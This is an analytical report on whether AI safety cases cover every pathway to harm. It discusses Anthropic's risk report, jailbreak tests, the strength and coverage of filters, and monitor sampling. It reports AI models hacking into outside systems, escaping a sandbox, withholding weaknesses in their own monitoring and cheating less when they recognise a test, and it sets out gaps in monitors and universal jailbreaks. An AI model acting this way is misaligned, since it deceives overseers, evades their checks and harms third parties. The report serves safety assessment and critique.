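Anthropic admits four limitations to its argument as a whole. The models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. They may realise they are being tested more often than it thinks. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Any of these could mean that Anthropic has rated a pathway too low, but it does not list the possibility of a ninth pathway among them. Anthropic concluded from the problem with its unfiltered feedback platforms that other unknown problems are now more likely, and that lesson applies to Claim 7 too.

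Some harm also falls outside the sum. thezvi points out that the threat model covers harm that a model does on purpose and explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He thinks most of the harm at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was incidental, including damage that models did to the company's own training process while pursuing other goals. A division can therefore be exhaustive within its definition and still leave out a kind of accident that has already happened.

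### From eight pathways to a ninth

thezvi rejects Claim 7 outright. He thinks the list is useful and necessary, but that ruling out eight pathways says little about the rest. His comparison is with a "held out test set", the examples that machine-learning researchers keep away from a model during training. If the model does well on them, it will probably do well on new examples too. Good results on the training examples prove much less, since the model may simply have memorised them. Anthropic wrote down eight dangers and thought about how to handle each one. Its success with those eight is like a result on training examples, and the next danger will be one that nobody prepared for.

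Anthropic's best reply is to point to its other claims, most of which don't depend on the pathway. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is right, a model that took a ninth pathway would leave evidence too. Similarly, a model with no inclination to do serious harm won't do it by an unlisted pathway. In the pilot report, Anthropic made such general points and found them reassuring about most of the salient pathways, though not sufficient on their own. thezvi agrees that a strong and very general version of Claim 1 would help in many areas, but says he still would not feel highly assured.

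The reply is weak in two ways. Much of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests, which a model with covert abilities might recognise. Evidence also helps only if somebody looks at it. Claude's break-ins were plain in the transcripts but went unnoticed for months because nobody had looked. Anthropic's monitors check for deception of the user, weakened security, deliberate sabotage, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. thezvi would add anything the monitor can't explain, which is sensible because a strange event could then reach a human even if nobody had thought of a category for it.

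Anthropic could also run something closer to a held-out test. One group would finalize the controls, and then another group that had never seen the list of eight would write new pathways. If the second group wrote 20 pathways, the controls stopped them all, and the 20 were a fair sample, Anthropic could say with 95 per cent confidence that the controls would let through no more than about 14 per cent of such pathways. That is a modest result for a lot of work, but it would be evidence about dangers the designers didn't have in mind.

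A METR staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. That suggests Anthropic's own search had found the worst weaknesses first, but it had still missed several, and it is not very reassuring that the known ones were worse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also found that Anthropic's February argument had missed a route to harm, in which AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate it.

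### Following a recognised method

An author who has no good way to divide up the possible vulnerabilities can instead describe how the team searched for them. If the case documents a HAZOP or an STPA, the reader has reason to believe that the team worked through the system methodically and looked beyond the dangers it already had in mind. The documentation also helps show that the company did what a competent developer would have done.

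Using a recognised method is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because the methods have poor records. HAZOP found only about a third of the hazards in the Danish plant's drawings, and the English hospital teams' FMEAs covered about 60 per cent of the reported incidents. An author who cites a method should therefore also cite how much it has found in past studies. "We carried out an FMEA" would then mean something like "we have probably found more than half", unless the author can explain why this search went better than most.

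Using a method also requires someone to decide what counts as harm. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model with a badly specified goal, which safety researchers have long treated as a hazard. They ask whether it counts only if it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or only if the model is also superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. Two teams could follow the same procedure correctly but produce lists with little in common because they defined harm differently.

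### Estimating what two teams missed

Agreement between separate teams is better evidence, because a reviewer can use it to estimate how many vulnerabilities both teams missed. This technique is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by tagging and releasing some, then checking what share of a later catch has tags. Software engineers use it to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

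Suppose one team finds 20 vulnerabilities in the chatbot and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of whatever is there, its 20 are two thirds of the total, and the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different vulnerabilities, so about 5 remain undiscovered. With lists this short, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

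The same calculation works for the two teams of pharmacists in Colombo, who listed 48 and 42 ways that dispensing could go wrong, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 48 × 42 / 24 = 84. The teams found 66 between them, which would leave about 18 that neither had thought of.

The estimate depends heavily on who decides whether two entries are the same. If one team wrote "Welsh" and the other wrote "languages with little training data", a generous reader would count a match but a strict one wouldn't. If the strict reader found only 6 matches in the chatbot lists instead of 10, the estimate would rise from 30 to 50. An author who wants a low estimate can get one by matching generously, so it is better for someone outside both teams to do the matching.

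Teams that think alike are harder to correct for. Suppose the chatbot has 50 vulnerabilities. People with the usual training might notice 30 of them, but the other 20 would never occur to either team. One team finds 20 of the noticeable 30, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is still 30. The teams conclude that they have missed 5 vulnerabilities when they have missed 25.

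Anything that draws two teams to the same vulnerabilities increases the overlap between their lists. The formula divides by the overlap, so the estimate comes out too low. If the teams have different specialities, the overlap shrinks and the estimate may come out too high. A developer can't tell from the lists alone whether the estimate is too low or too high. A low estimate is more dangerous in a safety case, and it is probably more common in AI, where staff read the same papers, move between the same few companies and increasingly use the same models to help them search.

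Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes what looks like a shared blind spot in AI companies' risk reports. Misalignment could spread from one AI to others while they are in use, and the risk may grow as companies give their models longer memories and more access to one another's work. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos had explicitly discussed this risk. If two of the other companies had compared their lists, they would not have found the omission, because both had left it out.

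A company can partly address this problem by testing its searchers on vulnerabilities it already knows about. Anthropic did something similar, probably to find out what its models knew, when it asked them to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring. Thezvi recounts that the models did not mention simple ways to disable the monitoring that did exist. A searcher that misses known weaknesses will probably miss unknown ones too. If the searcher is a model, it may instead have noticed the weaknesses and withheld them.

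An outside review counts as another search only if the reviewers look for vulnerabilities themselves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the section that contains Claim 7 on METR's behalf. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can judge the reasoning behind the eight pathways and add others from their own knowledge, but they can't find a pathway that could be discovered only by examining the company's systems.

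The formula can make a search look more complete than it is when the two searches are not independent, as happened with Anthropic's searches for break-ins. The first search found three incidents, and a later, wider scan found those three and one more. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none are missing. But Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the second scan. That scan deliberately included training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking, but it could find only what was in Anthropic's own records. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported another incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not yet assessed those transcripts.

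### Measuring how often surprises come

As a search nears its end, new kinds of finding should become rare. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to measure this while breaking German codes in the Second World War.

Suppose that outside testers send the chatbot company 200 independent findings, and staff sort them into types. Some types turn up dozens of times, but 12 types turn up only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is

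12 / 200 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

This is because 12 of the 200 findings, or 6 per cent, are each the only one of their type. Each of those 12 would have revealed a new type to someone who had already seen the other 199, and the next finding has about the same chance of doing so.

This estimate helps in deciding whether to keep searching. If 60 types had turned up only once, the chance of finding something new would be 30 per cent, and it would be foolish to stop. The estimate requires the findings to be independent. If 100 of them were one tester's rewordings of a single trick, there would be only 101 independent findings, and the chance of something new would be nearer 12 per cent. The estimate also doesn't measure how bad the next new type will be.

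The estimate does not hold against adversaries, because it assumes that the next finding will come about in the same way as the last 200 did, and an attacker has no reason to behave like a random tester. Once the company has blocked the familiar tricks, attackers will abandon them, and nearly every attack that succeeds will be of a new type. The 6 per cent was a fair description of what testers would send in, not the chance that an attacker would find something new. Collman and colleagues warn that against a system optimised to exploit edge cases, a defence that covers 99 per cent of the threat surface can succeed just 1 per cent of the time. The attacker only has to keep trying until it reaches the uncovered part.

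A new model can have the same effect without any attacker. OpenAI's long-running model got out of a sandbox where earlier models had given up. A year of test logs with few surprises from those earlier models would have produced a reassuring Good-Turing estimate, but it would not have helped predict what the new model did. An author who relies on a record of few surprises should say which model produced it and restart the count when the model changes.

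### Is completeness attainable for frontier AI?

Collman and colleagues reviewed five developers' safety frameworks in 2025 and concluded that none of the frameworks dealt properly with dangers nobody had listed. They compare frontier AI to a minefield, where a developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on the ones it can't yet detect. The frameworks included attempts at the first task, some touched on the second, and the third was largely absent.

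They think the third task matters much more in AI than in ordinary engineering, because the harm has no upper limit, while even the worst bridge collapse will not kill a billion people. A missed flaw in a bridge with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 50 people means 0.005 expected deaths, whereas a flaw in an AI system with the same chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 800,000. An omission that a bridge engineer could reasonably ignore might therefore determine whether an AI system is safe enough to build.

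Their best example comes from Anthropic's policy of March 2025. Anthropic promised to argue convincingly that it had evaluated every threat model that carried substantial risk. The same policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments, on the grounds that nobody yet understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues give Anthropic credit for mentioning the gap, but point out that not understanding a risk is no reason to think it small. Anthropic could have justified the omission by claiming that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage. They want developers to publish estimates for every source of risk, including those nobody has thought of, and to say how much risk they will accept.

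They accept that a number for unknown dangers would be a guess. It would still be useful, because a reader can argue with "2 per cent" more easily than with "low". Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. Claim 7 at least includes the unlisted pathways in the argument, and someone can dispute it. But Anthropic still rates its risks in words, and thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

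The argument from unbounded harm may rule out too much, though. If a tiny chance of extinction is enough reason to reject a system, then even a system with a perfect list must be rejected, because no list brings the chance to zero. The disagreement is then about how much risk is acceptable, and searching for more vulnerabilities won't settle it. Collman and colleagues do think that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence at the current level of understanding. They add, fairly, that readers don't have to share that view to see the gaps in the frameworks.

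Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a different reason for doubting that a case could be complete. Her subject is loss of control, and she considers even "nascent" a generous word for the science of it. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. She finds the companies' claims too vague to verify or disprove, and thinks no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, would put less effort into checking safety cases and more into producing evidence. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, test them in as many ways as they could, and publish the results.

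She is probably right that a shared list of pathways would be premature. But nobody can say that the companies' claims leave out important questions without some idea of what those questions are. Even a rough published list of questions would give authors and reviewers something from outside the company to compare a case with, and the kind of investigators Cotra wants could add to it as they learned more.

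Safety engineers are less troubled that the search for hazards has no end. Feakins and colleagues describe hazard identification as continuing throughout a system's life. The developer keeps a log of hazards, removes the ones it can, reduces the others, and records what remains, and a named person decides whether to accept it. On this view, a case can approach completeness but never quite reach it. Developers often write in similar terms. DeepMind's framework refers to the "main foreseeable paths" to harm, and OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues object that a hazard can cause harm even if nobody has foreseen it, and give the example of a scorpion killing an explorer who has never heard of scorpions.

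British safety engineers can stop reducing a risk once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that more effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the harm is the end of humanity, almost no precaution is grossly disproportionate, so a developer following this principle would have to keep reducing the risk almost indefinitely. The principle therefore does not seem to ease the problem of apparently infinite harm, although Feakins and colleagues suggest that it does.

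Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer will survive the vulnerabilities it misses and learn from them. The engineers at the Danish chemical plant did, because they could deal with the hazards that only start-up revealed. The AI companies also survived and learned in 2026. Their models broke into other organisations' systems and caused real damage, but the companies could investigate, make repairs and search again for vulnerabilities. The engineers' approach works for failures of that size, provided that each safety case has an expiry date and the next one starts from what went wrong.

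It doesn't work for a failure that nobody can undo, such as a dangerous model copying itself to computers that its developer can't reach. For such failures, a longer list is a poor substitute for controls that work whatever the pathway. Collman and colleagues note that nuclear plants have enough backup that even several unprecedented failures at once are often recoverable. The nearest equivalent for a hacking test would be to run it on a machine with no physical connection to the internet, which blocks every online route out, including those nobody has thought of.

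## What shows that a control works everywhere it is needed?

An inspector can check that a test machine has no internet connection by looking for the cable and the wireless card. Most controls on AI models are software, which is harder to inspect. A filter can do well in every test while a setting elsewhere turns it off.

Not every case needs controls. If a model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon, the developer can simply argue that, and DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the result an inability safety case. Once a model is capable enough to help, the argument has to rest on the measures that stop it. The author then has five things to show for each vulnerability. For the chatbot that is fluent in Welsh, they might look like this:

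| What the case has to show | In the Welsh example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The chatbot must not help a novice towards a biological weapon in any language it can write |
| Control | A filter trained on Welsh as well as English |
| Strength | The share of harmful Welsh requests that the filter stops, in a test by fluent speakers |
| Coverage | Proof that every Welsh request goes through the filter, in the app, the business channel and anywhere else |
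| Monitoring | An alarm that would go off within a day if the filter stopped working |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar sequence. Developers state the requirement, list the safeguards, gather evidence about them, plan regular reassessments and then decide whether all this is enough. The institute suggests turning rules about users into requirements for the safeguards, so that "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". It also suggests stating which attackers the developer has in mind. None of the five steps is specifically about coverage, though an author could address it when gathering evidence.

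Experience in aviation suggests that the requirement needs the most scrutiny. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that didn't cover all the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the requirements did not cover the failure of a single sensor.

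AI developers also have trouble writing a requirement that a control could clearly fail. Anthropic's policy called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to a weapon, and argues that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk. That is honest, but it sets no threshold for deciding whether obstacles are "significant". Clymer and colleagues do set a numerical limit on expected harm, but they rely on experts' guesses to calculate that harm.

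### Strength and coverage

The strength of a control is how often it stops the harmful attempts that reach it. Its coverage is the share of relevant traffic, users or situations to which the developer applies it. If people make ten harmful attempts a year on a chatbot and its filter stops 95 per cent of them, then on average 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 attempts succeed each year.

Now let 2 per cent of traffic bypass the filter. If the attempts are spread evenly over the traffic, the number that succeed is

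10 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.69.

If the attackers find the uncovered route, all ten succeed.

A company that looks only at the average can fix the wrong thing. If attempts are evenly spread, raising the filter's strength to 99 per cent reduces the successes from 0.69 to 0.30, while closing the gap reduces them only to 0.5, so improving the filter looks better. But if all the attackers know about the gap, a better filter makes no difference, and closing the gap cuts the successes from 10 to 0.5. With these numbers, closing the gap becomes the better choice once more than about 2 per cent of attempts come from people who have found it. A figure that combines strength and coverage, such as "our safeguards stop 93 per cent of attempts", is therefore accurate only if nobody looks for gaps.

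Real safeguards have many gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that safeguards against biological misuse were often much stronger than those against other kinds of misuse. Extra monitoring models sometimes watched for only one category of harm. Even within a category, users could get some models to answer certain malicious requests just by asking. Protection also varied with the type of access. A customer who can retrain a model, or who uses an interface that lacks some of the safeguards, may face weaker safeguards than someone using the public app.

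Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic lets certain customers with legitimate needs use its models without the real-time classifiers, after vetting each customer by hand. This is reasonable as long as the safety case counts those customers as not covered by the classifiers and relies on the vetting instead.

The summary table in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how easily a safety case can leave out coverage. According to the table, the company assesses its classifiers through bug bounties and other red-teaming, fixes the weaknesses it finds, vets exempted users, looks for attacks in circulation and protects the models from theft. These measures are worthwhile, but none would reveal a route on which the classifiers weren't running, and such a route existed at the time.

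One good way to prove coverage is to build the system so that the model accepts requests only from the filter. Otherwise, the company can compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the filter checked. The two counts have to come from different sources, because the filter's own log leaves out any request that bypassed the filter. Staff can also create gaps by accident. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from unintentionally running agents with weaker safeguards.

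### What a clean test proves

If the filter stops all 1,000 harmful requests that testers send, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If a filter misses a share *p* of harmful requests, its chance of stopping *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n* (the bound applied to the Nimrod's flights), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 requests the bound is 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty, which is what "95 per cent confidence" means here.

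The bound shrinks slowly, so showing that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound to roughly 0.5 per cent, and the ten failures in the toy case at the start of this report raise it to 1.7 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the attempts the filter will receive in use. As with the Good-Turing estimate, rewordings don't count as separate trials, so 50 requests reworded twenty times each may support a bound no better than 6 per cent. A low overall bound can also hide a weakness in one language. If 3,000 clean trials are spread evenly over 30 languages, the overall bound is 0.1 per cent, but the bound for Welsh alone is 3 per cent because only 100 of the trials were in Welsh.

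The bound is almost irrelevant against an attacker who adapts. If a filter misses 0.3 per cent of requests, an attacker who makes 1,000 sufficiently different attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through, and can then reuse whatever worked or post it online. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports on tests of 22 models in which 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. All 22 models were vulnerable, even though only about one attempt in 29 succeeded.

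More trials don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This matters little for a simple filter, but many controls depend on the model itself refusing or behaving honestly. The UK AI Security Institute notes that models can sometimes distinguish testing from real use. thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward at any cost, then gave it coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. It cheated significantly less when the setup presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and its reasoning often described not cheating as the desired behaviour. Thousands of runs of such a test without cheating would be good evidence about the model's behaviour in tasks presented as tests, but hardly any evidence about its behaviour in other work.

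### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Developers usually put several controls in a row. If the chatbot's own training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss 10 per cent of harmful attempts, only 0.1 per cent will get past all three, provided that each control's misses are independent of the others'.

This is right only if the misses are unrelated. If all three controls miss the same 10 per cent of requests, perhaps because those requests are in a language that none of the controls handles well, then 10 per cent get through. Testing each control separately would give the same scores whether or not the misses overlap. The UK AI Security Institute describes a version of this problem in which a capable model understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

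A common-cause failure, such as the flag that turned off both blocking and logging at Anthropic, also makes multiplication misleading. If a configuration error sends 1 per cent of requests to an unprotected copy of the model, the share that gets through is

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 per cent.

That is eleven times the figure from multiplication. Halving the miss rate of all three controls, which could take a year's work, would reduce it only to 1.0 per cent.

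Civil aviation rules say that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain. An AI developer could apply the same rule by listing every setting, service, account and person that more than one control depends on, and asking which controls would still work if each one failed. The developer would need to update the list whenever it added a control, because new controls bring new faults. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of adding a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, which engineers then have to analyse for its own ways of failing. For a chatbot, the addition might be a dashboard from which one employee can switch off every filter.

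In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks they had examined mentioned such architectural principles. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes defence in depth among its requirements. But having several layers doesn't show that they fail separately, and the simplest way to find out is to test them together.

### Clymer's safety case for misuse safeguards

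The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is the fullest published example of how to argue that misuse safeguards work. Their hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, runs classifiers on requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of weaknesses and updates its defences every 24 hours. The case measures these safeguards by how much of an attacker's time they use up, which is more useful than a failure rate when the attacker adapts.

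Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Members of a red team then try to get useful answers from the model, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered over time. Graders compare each answer with what the model would say without safeguards. The red team faces all the safeguards together except account bans, which would keep interrupting the work. Whenever a tester would have been banned, the developer adds to that tester's recorded time instead. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks.

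The results are meant to overstate the danger. The red team consists of hired specialists and members of the public competing for rewards, who should be more skilled than the average novice. They can tackle the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas a real novice would need particular answers at particular times. Contractors earn a bonus for increasing the measured risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Contractors should not own shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer that the model pass.

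The developer then feeds the results into a formula for the expected harm per year:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up time. If a novice is willing to spend 100 days on a weapon and evading the safeguards takes 60 of them, the novice gets only as far as someone with an unprotected model would in 40 days. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of success with an unprotected model is 5 per cent after 100 days and 1 per cent after 40. Ten attempts a year would then produce, on average, 0.5 successes without safeguards and 0.1 with them. The developer subtracts the successes that would have happened without AI. If those are 0.05 a year, the protected model adds 0.05 a year.

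The case also covers safeguards that weaken after release. The red team keeps working, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. To check that a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate an attack that suddenly appears and defeats all the safeguards. In their example run, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to use the attack. They assume that the attack doesn't increase the number of people who try to cause harm, which may be optimistic if it becomes famous. They acknowledge that the simulation is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and that a month would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days.

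Coverage gets much less attention. It falls mainly under claim C3, that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment. C3 is supported by the developer's own procedures and the judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Both could have been true of Anthropic in 2025, even though its own setting left the feedback platforms unfiltered. In the 100-day example, a novice who got a job on such a platform would spend no time evading safeguards and have the full 5 per cent chance of success. Testing every route to the model would strengthen C3.

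### How real safeguards have done

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report covers two large exercises. In the earlier one, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak a model protected by an early version of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions. If each hour were an independent trial, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of one success per 1,000 hours.

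Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons and a different version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Those four took about 50 hours each on average, and none took less than 33. The two exercises aren't directly comparable, and any comparison of effort would also have to include the hours of everyone who failed. But if one of the four published the method, other attackers could use it, no matter how many people had failed.

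The exercises tested the strength of versions that Anthropic did not release. Anthropic acknowledges that the deployed classifiers are smaller and were meant to block fewer innocent requests, so they may be easier to beat. It also reports newer tests of the versions it was about to release. Its own staff, outside partners and bounty hunters found a few potentially effective attacks, and Anthropic says it has a remedy for each. In Clymer's safety case, the developer has to show that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and an author citing the 3,000 hours would have to do the same.

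The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards from several developers by having experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. Biological safeguards improved greatly between two models released six months apart, but the experts still broke both. They needed 10 minutes of expert time for the first, using a weakness that was already public, and more than 7 hours for the second, which required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

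More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, so an author can't assume that a new model is at least as well protected as the old one.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to make each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each to break. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so other developers would find it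 hard to call them impractical.

Measurements of effort go out of date, though. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an automated tool can do in an afternoon what used to take an expert several days, a safety case that relies on the expert's time loses its support, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. The author should state when the test was done and what tools the attackers had.

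### Noticing that a control has failed

The harm from a broken control depends on how long it stays broken. If a filter fails twice a year and staff notice each failure within a day, it is down for about 0.5 per cent of the year. If they take three months each time, it is down for half the year. The Office of Rep. Casar complained to Anthropic that the earliest break-in it had disclosed by then went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

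An absence of alerts could mean that nothing bad happened or that the monitor is broken. Companies can tell the difference by regularly testing the monitor with activity it should detect. Anthropic does this in its bug bounty programme, where it runs its monitoring classifiers on people it pays to attack the system and checks whether the classifiers flag them.

Monitors have strength and coverage too. thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of how it monitored its staff's use of its models in 2026. One monitor checked all output containing extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. A newer monitor, which also received the prompts, checked a 25 per cent sample of exchanges in which a coding agent might do something with real consequences, and a 0.2 per cent sample of some other traffic that involved tools. A second stage discarded false alarms, and people reviewed about 50 cases a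 week.

If a model took ten separate harmful actions in the traffic sampled at 25 per cent, the newer monitor would have a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one. In the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent, the chance would be 2 per cent. Reading an action doesn't guarantee a response. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real alarms. If the first stage recognised 90 per cent of the harmful actions it read and the second passed on 40 per cent of those, each action in the 25 per cent sample's traffic would have a 9 per cent chance of reaching a person. The chance that at least one of ten would reach a person is 61 per cent.

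All these figures assume that a model spreads its harmful actions at random, as the 0.69 in the filter example did for attackers. Anthropic concedes that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some of what goes unmonitored. The UK AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that the choice of attacks in an evaluation can also make a monitor's results misleading. thezvi wants every output, however harmless it looks, to have some random chance of inspection, so that a model can never be sure that nobody is watching. Anthropic takes an additional sample of 0.02 per cent of all traffic, though not consistently, and the chance that it would include at least one of ten harmful actions is about 1 in 500.

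## How should a known gap be disclosed and its impact explained?

Suppose the chatbot company finds that the chatbot answered 50 million requests in November, but the filter checked only 49 million. The company now has reason to suspect a gap, but its safety case still claims that every request passes through the filter. The author has to attach the gap to the part of the argument it damages, usually with a defeater. If the author only mentioned the gap at the end of the document, the argument would still rely on a claim that is probably false.

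*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as the missing million requests. An undercutting defeater breaks an inference, as in the earlier objection that all the test requests were in English. An undermining defeater weakens the evidence itself, as when the people who graded the test counted half-answers as refusals.

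The first step in addressing a gap depends on the type of defeater. If a claim is false, the author has to change the system or claim less. If an inference is broken, a further test may be enough, and if the grading was bad, it has to be redone. Listing all of these as "limitations" hides which fix each one needs.

### Following one doubt through Assurance 2.0

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case used Assurance 2.0, which has a set procedure for handling defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, allow the procedure to begin with a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Whoever has the doubt adds it to the diagram of the argument, pointing at the claim, inference or evidence in question. The affected claim then counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. This is strict, since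 the doubt may turn out to be silly, but it means nobody can call the case finished until the doubt is resolved.

At the chatbot company, an engineer attaches the defeater "some requests may skip the filter" to the claim that the filter checks everything. The team then investigates whether the missing requests might be automatic checks that the servers send each other, with no text from any user. Showing that would refute the defeater, and the case would stand. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping refuted defeaters on file, because a later reviewer who compares the same two numbers will have the same worry and can read the answer.

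Here, the logs show that the requests came from 40 business customers who still use an old version of the company's interface, which bypasses the filter. The investigation has sustained the defeater, so the company has to repair either the system or the safety case. It can send the old interface's traffic through the filter, or it can exclude the old interface from the top-level claim. If it excludes the interface, somebody has to decide separately whether that interface may stay open.

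The remaining option is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. To do so, the company has to show that the risk is below its threshold for concern, taking into account the chance that it has misjudged the doubt and the worst that could happen if it has. The unfiltered interface would fail this test because an attacker who found it would face no filter.

Suppose the company repairs the interface, and the two counts then agree except for about one request in 100,000. The team is fairly sure that these requests arrive just before midnight, so one system counts them on one day and the other on the next, but it can't check every case. It can reasonably accept this doubt because the gap is small and nothing suggests that an attacker could choose to have a request fall into it. If an attacker could, even a gap this small would be serious.

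Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into four levels:

- Significant: the doubt is above the threshold by itself, so the developer has to remove it or reduce it.
- Minor: it is below the threshold, but many such doubts together might exceed it. As they put it, "10 might be OK, but not 100".
- Manageable: the developer has looked at a whole class of minor doubts and found that their number and combined severity are below the threshold.
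- Negligible: the doubts are so trivial that even a large number of them doesn't matter, such as warnings about the style in which programmers wrote the code.

A finished case may contain only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable.

Accepting a doubt, or defeater, has the same effect on the diagram as repairing the system, because the affected claims count as supported again. An author under pressure to finish could therefore close a case by marking its defeaters as accepted. The method guards against this with written justifications. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, call it crucial that people make these judgements consciously and record them in the case. This safeguard still depends on someone reading the justifications and being willing to reject them.

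Safety engineers disagree about whether evaluators should see the old defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, quote a colleague who thinks that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Their software can hide or show the defeaters to suit either view. Showing them seems better for judging completeness, because a reviewer can learn a lot about the search from the doubts the team considered and rejected.

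### Counting the doubts that are gone

The idea that confidence grows as doubts are removed goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein turned this into a way of arguing for safety called eliminative argumentation. The person making the argument starts from "the system is unsafe" and tries to refute every reason for believing it. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as the "absence of doubt". Engineers have used the approach on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

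Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed electric light. The electrician rules out faults in the bulb, switch and wiring, and concludes that the light works. Someone then objects that all three might be fine today and fail next week. The electrician ruled out every fault on the list, but the list covered only present faults, and the customer presumably wants a light that keeps working.

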